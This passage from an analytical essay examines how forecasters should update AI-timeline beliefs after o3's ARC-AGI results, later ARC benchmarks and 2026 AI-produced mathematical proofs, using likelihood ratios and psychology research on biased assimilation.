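Ord had made his side of this argument in January in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). Charts of o3's performance used a logarithmic scale for cost, so each equal step to the right multiplied the spending. A straight line on such a chart means that costs rise exponentially for steady gains, even though it looks like healthy progress. Ord called this "the characteristic signature of brute force", but he guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force. The published data couldn't settle the question, since nobody had shown results for o1 and o3 at the same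 cost.

In January 2025, Chollet wrote on Bluesky that people didn't appreciate how simple ARC-AGI-1 was. He had designed it as the most basic possible test of *fluid intelligence*, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems. He took failure as a sign of an almost total inability to adapt, but a system that passed had shown only "non-zero fluid intelligence," which revealed little about how close it was to human intelligence.

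If that is right, how a pass affects someone's timelines depends on why those timelines were long. A person who thought language models could never adapt to anything new had just seen strong evidence against that belief. Someone who thought the models could already adapt a little, but still needed decades of work, had expected a result like this.

### Separating the score from the cost

"It passed" and "it passed at this cost" are different evidence statements, and they can have likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1. The ratio for both facts together is a product:

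P(pass, costly|S) / P(pass, costly|L) = [P(pass|S) / P(pass|L)] × [P(costly|pass, S) / P(costly|pass, L)]

Suppose a pass has a 60% chance of happening under short timelines and a 20% chance under long ones, a ratio of 3. Suppose also that a pass has a 20% chance of being very costly under short timelines and an 80% chance under long ones, a ratio of 1/4. The combined ratio is 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, so a very costly pass slightly favours long timelines.

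| What an observer learns | Ratio | Forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| It passed | 3 | 75% |
| It passed cheaply | 12 | 92% |
| It passed at very high cost | 0.75 | 43% |

An observer who hears about the pass on Friday and the cost on Saturday goes from 50% to 75% and then to 43%. The second step will feel like a large disappointment, though the overall change is only seven points. If the ratio for the cost were 1/2, the same person would drop from 75% to 60%. They would still be disappointed by the cost, but they would think short timelines more likely than they did before the release.

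With these figures, the cost reverses the update only if a pass is more than three times as likely to cost that much under long timelines as under short ones. There are several reasons to doubt that o3's cost was that informative.

o3 scored 75.7% in the cheaper run, which used only six samples per task, and the extra samples in the larger run added 11.8 percentage points. At the current estimate of $26 per task, the cheaper run cost about five times as much as a person, while the larger one cost roughly 900 times as much. ARC Prize had earlier reported that Ryan Greenblatt reached 43% with an older model, GPT-4o, by having it write 2,048 programs per task and checking each against the examples. o3 did much better with six samples, which is hard to explain by search alone, although it had trained on ARC tasks and each of its samples was very long.

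High prices also matter less if they fall quickly. Ord cited an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year. Compute was also becoming about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these lower costs by a factor of about 4 a year, so a thousandfold reduction would take about five years. He concluded that OpenAI had given an early view of what would be possible at ordinary cost around 2030, and that people who judged progress by the three months between o1 and o3 would overestimate how fast AI was moving. This is a good reason to reduce the ratio for the pass, but a weaker reason to push the combined ratio below 1, because even an extremely expensive system would satisfy the short-timeline hypothesis.

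Some observers found the spending itself encouraging. Shortly before the o3 announcement, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it would be "a big deal" if a model got significantly better results by generating a million tokens on a problem rather than a hundred thousand. o3 kept improving as it went from about 335,000 tokens per task to 57 million, so spending more could still improve performance at a scale where the three writers thought it might not. They had expected such gains mainly on problems with clear right answers, which ARC tasks have, so the result doesn't show that the method works everywhere. They also warned against taking future price cuts for granted.

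A ratio of 1/4 for the cost therefore seems too strong. A ratio close to 1 is reasonable for the six-sample run, and even a ratio of 1/2 for the 1,024-sample run would leave the combined ratio at 1.5.

### Whether anyone moved towards longer timelines

Chollet wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would need updating for o3, and he clearly meant upwards. Marcus stood by the AGI predictions he had first offered to bet on in 2022. He wrote that many basic problems remained unsolved and that the demo didn't change this, which amounts to a likelihood ratio near 1.

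Ord advised against updating "our views on AI progress much" because the data was weak evidence. His April thread was less favourable to o3, but he was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller model that used a thousandth of the compute and did break the earlier trend. He does not say in any of these statements that advanced AI had become less likely by any particular date.

So o3 is a clear case of one side updating a lot and the other declining to update. The senior staff member in 80,000 Hours' account did lengthen a forecast during 2025, but did so because reasoning models hadn't become much better at everyday tasks. A combined ratio of 0.75 is still a coherent reading of o3's score, though neither Marcus nor Ord endorsed it.

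### What happened to the assumptions

Four months later, the sceptics seemed to be right. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports tests of the version of o3 that OpenAI released. On ARC-AGI-1, it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, and ARC Prize had checked that it was easy for people. On that test, o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium.

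This was far below Chollet's 30%, but it wasn't a fair test of his forecast. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from December's. It had less compute available, and OpenAI had not trained it directly on ARC tasks. At high effort, it returned answers to only 15 of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, too few for a fair score. Still, the drop from 53% to 3% on puzzles of the same kind suggests that any ability the model had to adapt was narrow.

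The scores then rose quickly. In the table below, the ARC-AGI-2 result for December 2025 comes from ARC Prize. The ARC-AGI-3 scores for March and July 2026 come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues), and the results for December 2026 come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date | Test | System | Score | Cost or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
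| April 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Released o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 per task |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 24% | $0.20 per task |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Contest winner | 91.25% | Runs offline |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Verified by ARC Prize |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole set, standard harness |
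| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Standard harness |

The people who told Ord that costs would fall were right, and costs fell faster than he expected. His best guess had been that AI would beat 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at human-level cost in less than six years. Within two years, *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) described a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard for the harder ARC-AGI-2. It ran an open-source language model for twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. At an assumed $1 per processor-hour, the run would cost $48, or about 40 cents per task for a set of 120. A fourfold yearly fall over two years would only have reduced o3's cost from $4,560 to about $285 per task.

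Part of that difference comes from comparing unlike systems, since Frieder adapted a general model to a puzzle contest. Specialisation can raise scores on these tests considerably. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored less than a tenth as much, although it was far more capable in almost every other respect. Treating ARC-AGI-2 as a direct measure of general ability would have ranked the two the wrong way round, so the doubts about construct validity were justified.

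The sceptics' assumption that heavy search leads nowhere was less accurate. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to a single task, as the defining theme of that year. Frieder's system is similar. Several agents independently write and test programs for a puzzle, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. Researchers were still using search in 2026, at a much lower cost.

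ARC-AGI-3 tests the brute-force reading more directly because its scoring penalises trial and error. The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes in an unfamiliar game with the number people need on their first try. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even in games it solved. With OpenAI's own harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

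Higher reasoning effort raised Astra's score and lowered its running cost. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% for $38,166 at low effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. Raising o3's score by 12 points had taken 172 times the compute.

In December 2024, Marcus said he saw no progress on the core problem of generalisation. After Astra's release, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built explicit symbolic models of unfamiliar games, an approach he had advocated for nearly a decade. He considered the robustness of this ability the key open question. Earlier AI models had failed to understand such games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which the models correctly saw what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

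Sceptics now had a different explanation for a high score. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited the software around the model, much as critics of o3 had credited the compute. Harnesses do make a large difference. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol improved when it could retain its reasoning and condense long histories. But a special harness can explain only the gap between Astra's 62.7% and its 99.9%, not the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% between July and September.

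In 2024, Chollet proposed that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create any task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-3 consisted of such tasks when it launched. The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that humans could solve every environment, while the best model scored about half a percent. The gap largely closed within six months.

According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Many people might find those tasks difficult too, in which case a low AI score wouldn't be evidence of the gap that Chollet described in 2024.

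## The 2026 mathematics proofs: preview of automated research or narrow skill

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved mathematics problems, including some that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A sceptic could say that a high score on ARC-AGI proved little because most people find its puzzles easy, but that objection doesn't apply to these problems. Observers disagreed about whether a system that can solve them will soon be able to do other work, starting with AI research.

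### What the agents did and what people did

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a fluid that obeys them and starts out smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the answer is yes, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The proof describes how a fluid that starts at rest under a smooth outside force can form a vortex that shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

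The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on the problem, roughly 2,300 times as many as o3 had used per puzzle in its larger ARC run. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Critics of o3 could point out that a person would solve the same puzzle for $5, but nobody had solved Navier–Stokes, so the cost is a much weaker reason to discount the proof.

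People still made important decisions. OpenAI's staff set agents to work on every open Millennium Prize Problem and a few others, with separate groups looking for a proof and a disproof. Nearly 100 agents settled a question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, in about 50 hours. The staff then judged the related Navier–Stokes problem the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other problems, and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect each group's most useful ideas and share them with the others.

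The basic strategy came from people too. Quanta Magazine reports that the work relied heavily on a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced infinite speeds by combining an endless series of well-behaved solutions. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the agents found a way to make the force smooth.

An adequate evidence statement would include these details and the number of attempts. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems. If the agents had an independent 10% chance of solving each one, they had a 47% chance of solving at least one, which is the right figure for judging how surprising the success was. In *A Modest Proposal*, Peter Woit of Columbia University wanted OpenAI to document its agents, prompts and training data. He suggested mathematicians could treat a result differently if someone got it just by telling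 an agent to solve a problem. Forecasters need the same information, because the less people steered the agents, the more evidence the proof provides about automated research.

More famous problems soon followed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November when AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, as well as proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes. Its writer, Carl Franzen, adds that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.

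### How closely AI research resembles mathematics

Patel bases his forecast for 2030 on AI research. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within a couple of months. He expects this to compress so much progress into a single year that other fields soon follow.

Patel's argument depends on the two fields having different aims. Mathematicians want to understand mathematical ideas, and he thinks they care about obscure conjectures mainly because these might lead to new theories. AI companies want recipes that make training more efficient or models smarter, and they can use a recipe without knowing why it works. Working through thousands of well-defined questions therefore has limited value in mathematics but would be enormously valuable in AI research.

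Mathematicians' complaints about AI proofs fit this account. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to prove another result about the Euler equations. Buckmaster called the first proof he received "the most horrendous I have ever read". Lean had verified the result, but the English explanation was barely readable, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The mathematician Matt Baker writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that the purpose of mathematical research is to understand mathematical ideas better. By that standard, an unreadable proof leaves much of the work undone.

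This is a poor reason to doubt what the proofs imply about AI. Buckmaster himself compared the moment to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov at chess and wrote of the "sheer magnitude" of what the models could do. An AI company would also be happy with a training method that worked, even if nobody could explain it elegantly.

Ord's objection is more serious, because it concerns the ability to ask the right questions, which AI researchers need too. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord expects machines to automate proof, as they have automated earlier mathematical tasks. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, until computers took over that work in the twentieth century. Software later automated most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations. Ord thinks that once proof is automated too, mathematicians would still have to ask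 the right questions and open new fields.

He supports this with a counting argument. More mathematical statements fit on one line of a journal page than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could settle any statement in a microsecond, working through them all, would still not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out. Even if it could also judge whether a question is interesting, it would have to look at too many bad ones. People somehow find good questions while considering hardly any of the others.

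Ord also argues that a yes/no question contains all the information in the eventual theorem except one bit, the answer. In that sense, the Clay Institute's description of the Navier–Stokes problem had given the agents nearly all the information in the theorem, though finding the proof was still extremely hard.

Patel's reply, that AI solved a Millennium problem without the ability to ask powerful questions, changes Ord's point in two ways. Patel adds a result that Ord had not seen, since Ord dated his essay 23 August, about two weeks before the agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. Patel also says that the systems lack the ability, whereas Ord wrote only that there was little evidence "either way", partly because nobody has a good benchmark for asking questions. If the systems do have some of this ability, Patel's case becomes stronger.

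Patel and Ord both give examples of ideas that people could have had earlier, but they draw opposite lessons from them. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind modern language models, published in 2017. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented it two years sooner, since many already knew that its central mechanism was useful. To Patel, this suggests that persistence and a wide knowledge of neighbouring fields are enough for major advances in AI. Ord's examples are the geometries of curved spaces, higher dimensions and fractals. Somebody could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon, but people took another two thousand years to think of them. Since people already had the knowledge they needed, a machine with more knowledge and patience wouldn't necessarily have found these ideas.

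Patel's example is more relevant because it comes from AI research, and a delay of two years suggests that the field's good ideas are relatively easy to find. But it is a single example, chosen with hindsight. The idea also looks easy to find partly because we now know which of the many ideas available in 2015 were worth combining.

Ord's essay was a response to people who thought human mathematicians' days were numbered, but it gives no reason to expect long timelines. He gives no date, and he accepts that AI may take over asking questions and opening fields "very swiftly".

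### From faster research to expert ability everywhere

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about a later part of Patel's argument. When the two met on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Patel asked Erdil why he thought extreme superintelligence was unlikely to come soon. Erdil said he and Kokotajlo differed mainly in how much they believed in a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI systems with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed supply of real data find ways to use both more efficiently. This produces better AI systems, which find further improvements. The loop continues through many orders of magnitude and might deliver ten years of progress in six months.

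Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated during 2027. He expected a large acceleration to follow, and thought AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, would then disappear fairly quickly.

Erdil could therefore accept everything Patel says about mathematics and still reject his forecast. A mathematical agent needs little more than computing power for reasoning, while an AI researcher also needs computing power to test ideas by training models. If computing power for these experiments is the main limit, thousands of brilliant automated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results.

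Erdil's timelines have shortened, as Patel's have. On an Epoch AI podcast in 2025, he discussed a written debate from November 2023, when his timelines and Kokotajlo's differed by a factor of about ten, and said he had been too pessimistic about progress in mathematics. Patel titled the opening segment of his April 2025 podcast with Erdil "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil's median for full automation is now 2040, though "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean exactly the same thing, and he doesn't attribute the change to any one result.

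Even a successful self-improvement loop would have to make AI better at more than AI research. Readers raised this objection after Patel published his essay, and he replied on 24 November in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader wrote that he used AI at work all day and saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel largely agreed, saying that AI was still worse than humans at almost everything, and that GPT-6 could solve Millennium problems but couldn't be his video editor. But he argued that GPT-6 was far better than GPT-3 at basically everything, though both were narrow. If automated researchers made that much progress again in a single year, he said, the next systems would be broadly capable.

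Cindy Wu raised a harder objection on X. An AI system can improve a score only after somebody has defined it, and she thinks that turning vague goals into measures that systems can't cheat is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Companies judge the first stage of training by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, which is easy to check. He also argued that real advances in learning tend to improve many measures at once. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked well for producing text and images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models later became useful elsewhere.

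He had also commissioned Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, to compare public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in that first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and generating synthetic data, which AI researchers can do without being experts in other fields.

This answers only part of Wu's objection. She was worried about goals that lack a good measure, and the text-prediction stage of training already had one. Patel's point about many measures is better, because a trick that inflates one score is unlikely to raise twenty unrelated ones. But people disagree about how widely reasoning models improved, as the staff member's change of mind in 80,000 Hours' account shows.

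### Why doubt alone can't reverse the update

All these arguments depend on the assumption that skill at checkable, well-defined problems will carry over to AI research and then to other work. For this to be true, AI must become good at AI research, research must keep accelerating without a matching increase in computing power, and the resulting systems must be good at nearly everything. Suppose Anna gives each of these conditions a 90% chance, provided that the ones before it hold, and Ben gives each 60%. Anna then gives the whole assumption a 73% chance and Ben gives it 22%, although neither is extreme about any single condition.

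These invented figures give the probability that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026:

| | Short timelines | Long timelines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The skill carries over | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The skill doesn't carry over | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

In the bottom row, progress in mathematics has no connection with progress elsewhere, so the proof is equally likely either way. Averaging the rows gives these updates for observers who start at 50%:

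| | Chance that the skill carries over | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Ratio | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 73% | 0.52 | 0.23 | 2.28 | 50% → 70% |
| Ben | 22% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 1.31 | 50% → 57% |
| Someone certain that it doesn't | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | 50% → 50% |

Ben doubts most of Patel's argument but still moves slightly towards short timelines. More doubt would bring his ratio closer to 1 but never below it, because with these figures the proof is at least 30% likely under short timelines and at most 30% likely under long ones. This holds even if an observer thinks the skill is more likely to carry over in one case than in the other.

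As with a doubtful benchmark, a ratio below 1 requires a reason why the evidence was *more* probable under long timelines. The best candidate is that the AI's skills are so uneven: it solves a problem open for 90 years but can't edit a video. An observer might have expected more even skills in a world close to expert-level AI.

The evidence would then be the proof together with this gap. If the proof is three times as likely under short timelines as under long ones, the gap has to be more than three times as likely under long timelines to outweigh it, as with o3's cost. That is impossible for anyone who thinks that, given the proof, the gap had at least a one in three chance under short timelines, because its probability under long timelines would have to exceed 100%.

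The probability of the gap under short timelines depends on how an observer imagines those timelines. If AI improves evenly until it reaches expert level everywhere, such a large gap in 2026 would be surprising. Patel instead imagines that AI becomes very good at research first, and that automated research then removes its other weaknesses. On that path, he should expect to see a gap now. Suppose the gap has a 10% chance if progress is even, a 90% chance if research comes first, and a 90% chance under long timelines. Suppose also that the proof was equally likely on both short-timeline paths.

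| Share of short-timeline probability on "research first" | Gap's likelihood if short | Ratio for the gap | Ratio for proof and gap | Forecast, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 2.47 | 71% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.67 | 62.5% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 46% |

Two people could thus accept the proof, agree that AI can't yet edit videos, and correctly update in opposite directions, as long as they disagree about what the last few years before expert-level AI should look like. Someone in the bottom row should also become much more confident that, if timelines are short, research will come first. Another year of brilliant mathematics and poor video editing would then lengthen their forecast less.

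### Whether any sceptic argues this

Few people seem to have made the stronger argument about the autumn proofs. Ord says the evidence about asking questions is thin in both directions. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to give a software-only singularity high credence, which is a reason for a small update rather than a reversed one. Less than three weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the futurist Ramez Naam published a sceptical case about self-improving AI, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The economics writer Noah Smith summarises it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) as an argument that an intelligence explosion isn't imminent. Someone can believe that and still think an explosion became a little more likely in September.

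The mathematician Daniel Litt came closer before the autumn results. Epoch AI interviewed him under the headline that AI's mathematical abilities could be jagged, or very strong in some areas and weak in others, for a long time. Lasting jaggedness would make success on one problem a poor guide to success on the next, which mostly pushes the ratio towards 1. The ratio falls below 1 only if jaggedness is also rarer in worlds where expert-level AI is close, and Patel's research-first path is a reason to doubt that.

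The staff member described by 80,000 Hours did reason in the stronger way, treating AI's failure to carry its excellence in some areas over to others as a reason for a longer timeline. But that was in 2025, before AI had solved any Millennium problem. The case for moving towards long timelines after the proofs is coherent, but few people have made it so far.

### What would test the assumption

Patel proposes several measures of general progress, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also suggests counting the open mathematical problems that AI solves. That count would be easy to keep, but it wouldn't settle this dispute, since both sides already expect AI to do well on such problems. The general relativity test is much better, because a system would have to find a new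 way of describing the world without being given the question. The training data and instructions would have to exclude any hint of later physics.

Evidence about automated AI research already exists. Patel cites Anthropic's report that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI's figures for the 10% of researchers who used AI most, whose daily use of coding agents rose from around $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. Both companies' figures are self-reported and measure how much work AI does, not how much faster the field advances. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled is more useful, though it covers well-scoped tasks. If AI's share of the work rose from 26% to 80% and the pace of progress barely changed, that would be strong evidence that something else, such as computing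 power or the choice of questions, was holding research back.

Testing Erdil's doubt requires a different comparison. AI companies keep buying more chips, so faster progress could come from the added computing power and be weak evidence about a software-only loop. Observers would have to estimate how quickly models improve for a fixed amount of computing, then check whether that rate keeps rising as AI does more of the research.

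Asking good questions is the hardest ability to test. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), worries that people are mining the supply of good, fruitful open problems "in a non-renewable fashion". If AI systems posed problems that leading mathematicians chose to work on, they would add to that supply and give Ord some of the evidence he is missing. Judging whether a new idea is profound can take far longer. Patel discussed this in June with Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. According to the segment's title, checking a conceptual breakthrough can take a century, so the results might arrive well after 2030.

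A quicker test is whether AI can do the work of Patel's video editor. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in about a year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and he expects the resulting systems to be generally capable, as humans are. If AI takes over AI research and the best systems still can't edit his videos a year or two later, the research-first path can no longer explain the gap.

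## How to tell a reasoned reading from a biased one

Two people can correctly update in opposite directions after the same AI release. They can also diverge because each accepts the evidence that suits them and finds fault with the rest. Their forecasts may look the same in both cases, so an outsider has to ask how each person judged the evidence and how they would have interpreted a different result.

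### An experiment on the death penalty

In the best-known study of biased reading, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper showed 48 undergraduates two studies they had invented on whether the death penalty deters crime. One reported a deterrent effect and the other reported none.

In a procedure described by Guess and Coppock (2020), psychologists surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. For each study they were shown, the students first read a card that gave only the result, and rated how it had changed their beliefs on a scale from −8 to 8. They then read about the study's method and criticisms of it, judged how convincing the study was, and rated the change in their beliefs again. The psychologists varied which method came with which result, so a real difference in quality between the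 methods can't explain the ratings.

| Average rating | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How convincing: study that found deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study that found none | −1.8 | 0.1 |
| Change in belief, result only: deterrence | +1.9 | +0.7 |
| Change in belief, result only: none | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Change in belief, full details: deterrence | +0.7 | −1.0 |
| Change in belief, full details: none | +0.7 | −0.8 |

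When they knew only the result, both groups shifted their views in the same direction. Their views diverged after they read the details and criticisms, and supporters then reported believing more strongly in deterrence even after reading the study that found no deterrent effect. News of an AI release often arrives in the same order, with the score first and the cost, training data and harness later.

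Lord and colleagues called their explanation *biased assimilation*. People accept evidence for their own view at face value and examine contrary evidence critically, so mixed findings seem to support what they already believe. As Jern and colleagues point out, Lord's team criticized the students in the 1979 paper for using evidence they had already judged in the light of a belief to strengthen that same belief. They didn't fault anyone for doubting a surprising study, since a reader should be suspicious of, for example, a herbal cure for cancer.

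The experiment is weaker evidence of polarization than its fame suggests. The students reported their own changes of mind, and Guess and Coppock write that no replication measuring views before and after has found attitude polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that polarization happens, but infrequently. The original study also had no control group, because everyone saw the same mixed evidence. Guess and Coppock gave that mix to 118 people online and got similar self-reports. But when they randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence for each side, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence.

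Most public reactions to AI releases are self-reports too. The statement "This makes me more sceptical than ever" is poor evidence that someone lowered their forecast. A dated forecast from before the release is much better evidence.

### How a careful reader could do the same

Jern and colleagues show that correct reasoning could also have produced the 1979 results. Suppose Alice thinks there is an 80% chance that the death penalty works, and an 80% chance that most experts believe it doesn't. She also expects researchers to tend to find what they already believe. If the experts are right, 90% of studies will support them. If they are wrong, their bias offsets the true effect and the studies split evenly.

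The probability that two studies disagree in a given order is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% if the experts are wrong and 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% if they are right. The mixed evidence makes Alice more inclined to think the experts are wrong, so her confidence in the death penalty rises from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the opposite beliefs about both the death penalty and the experts, so his confidence falls from 20% to 12%.

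Nobody knows whether the students made these assumptions, and Jern and colleagues don't claim they did. Alice and Bob can't both be right about what most experts think. A survey of experts could settle that, so this defence of their reasoning would be easy to check.

Jern and colleagues designed a diagnosis task to control what people assumed, and recruited 417 participants online. A patient had one of four diseases, divided into two classes, and a chart showed how common each disease was. Participants said which class they thought more likely, then saw two contradictory test results. In one condition, one test pointed to the most common disease in the favoured class and the other test pointed to the rarest disease in the other class. The result for the rare disease was probably a mistake, so participants should have become more confident. In another condition, one test pointed to the rarer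 disease in the favoured class and the other test pointed to the more common disease in the other class, so participants should have become less confident. In a control condition, the results indicated only the classes, not specific diseases, and should not have changed participants' confidence.

Some participants also had to choose which test was more likely to be accurate. Of these, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% in the control condition, and 63% became less confident when they should have, compared with 39%. Participants who weren't asked this question most often became less confident, even when they should have become more confident. Jern and colleagues call this "qualified support" for their account, which seems right because participants took their starting beliefs into account roughly correctly, but many still changed their confidence in the wrong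 direction.

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2025), in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization*, repeated the task with 314 people and found that they diverged less than ideal Bayesian reasoners would. An ideal reasoner who started at 65% would have ended above 80%, but participants' average confidence rose no more than in the control condition. A model of someone who can consider only two possibilities at once best fitted their answers. In a second study of 1,206 people, half learned that one of the possible answers would raise their taxes by 5%, but this had no significant effect on how they updated.

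Unlike commentators on AI, these participants had no public record to defend. The experiments suggest that people can diverge without being biased, but they can't show how an expert with ten years of published predictions reads the next release.

### Asking about the other outcomes

The rule that a forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that might replace it is called *conservation of expected evidence*. It also gives a way to test an individual reading. With S for the short-timeline hypothesis and E for the result:

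P(S) = P(E) × P(S|E) + P(not E) × P(S|not E)

Anna started at 80% and put the chance of a pass at 52%. A pass would raise her estimate to 92% and a fail would lower it to 67%. Weighted by their chances, these average to her starting estimate of 80% (0.52 × 92% + 0.48 × 67%).

The rule also limits the size of each update. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the next model will disappoint, and would gain two percentage points of confidence if it did. They must then lose 18 points if it doesn't, because 0.9 × 2 = 0.1 × 18. A person who nearly always predicts correctly should therefore gain little confidence from each success and lose a lot from each failure.

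With more than two outcomes, the averaging works in the same way. Here are the invented figures used earlier for a system like o3, for an observer who starts at 50%:

| Outcome | Likelihood if short | Likelihood if long | Overall chance | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes cheaply | 48% | 4% | 26% | 92% |
| Passes at very high cost | 12% | 16% | 14% | 43% |
| Fails | 40% | 80% | 60% | 33% |

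Each likelihood column adds up to 100%, so no hypothesis can make every outcome more probable than its rival does. An observer who moved to 43% after an expensive pass should agree that a cheap pass would have greatly raised their probability of short timelines.

A sceptic might say that an expensive pass is brute force, that a cheap pass would have shown the puzzles were too easy, and that a failure would have shown AI can't reason. This sceptic is updating incorrectly, because all three outcomes count as support for long timelines. An enthusiast makes the same mistake by saying that a cheap pass shows intelligence, an expensive one shows that money can buy intelligence, and a failure shows only that the next model will do better. Treating the failure as neutral doesn't fix this, because the other two outcomes would still make the enthusiast more confident on average.

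People can answer a hypothetical in whatever way makes them look consistent, but sometimes the hypothetical outcome later happens. Systems could later solve harder ARC puzzles for well under a dollar each, so anyone who took o3's cost as evidence against short timelines should have partly reversed that update. Likewise, anyone impressed by o3's 87.5% should have been less impressed after the released version scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2.

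### Likelihoods chosen after the result

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. It distorts a likelihood ratio when it affects one hypothesis more than the other. Suppose two observers would both have said in January 2026 that AI had a 30% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year under short timelines and 10% under long ones, a ratio of 3. In September, once the outcome is known, the one who favours long timelines might reason that AI was bound to get good at proofs because they are easy to check, and raise the 10% to 30%. The ratio becomes 1. The one who favours short timelines might remember having expected it and raise the 30% to 60%, for a ratio of 6. Both would sincerely believe they were reporting what they had always thought.

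Choosing which features of a release to discuss can distort a forecast even more, even if everything said about them is true. Suppose a release has ten independent features, five with a likelihood ratio of 2 for short timelines and five with a ratio of 1/2. Together they cancel out, so a forecast of 50% should stay at 50%. Someone who counts only the five that favour short timelines gets a combined ratio of 32 and moves to 97%, while someone who counts only the other five moves to 3%.

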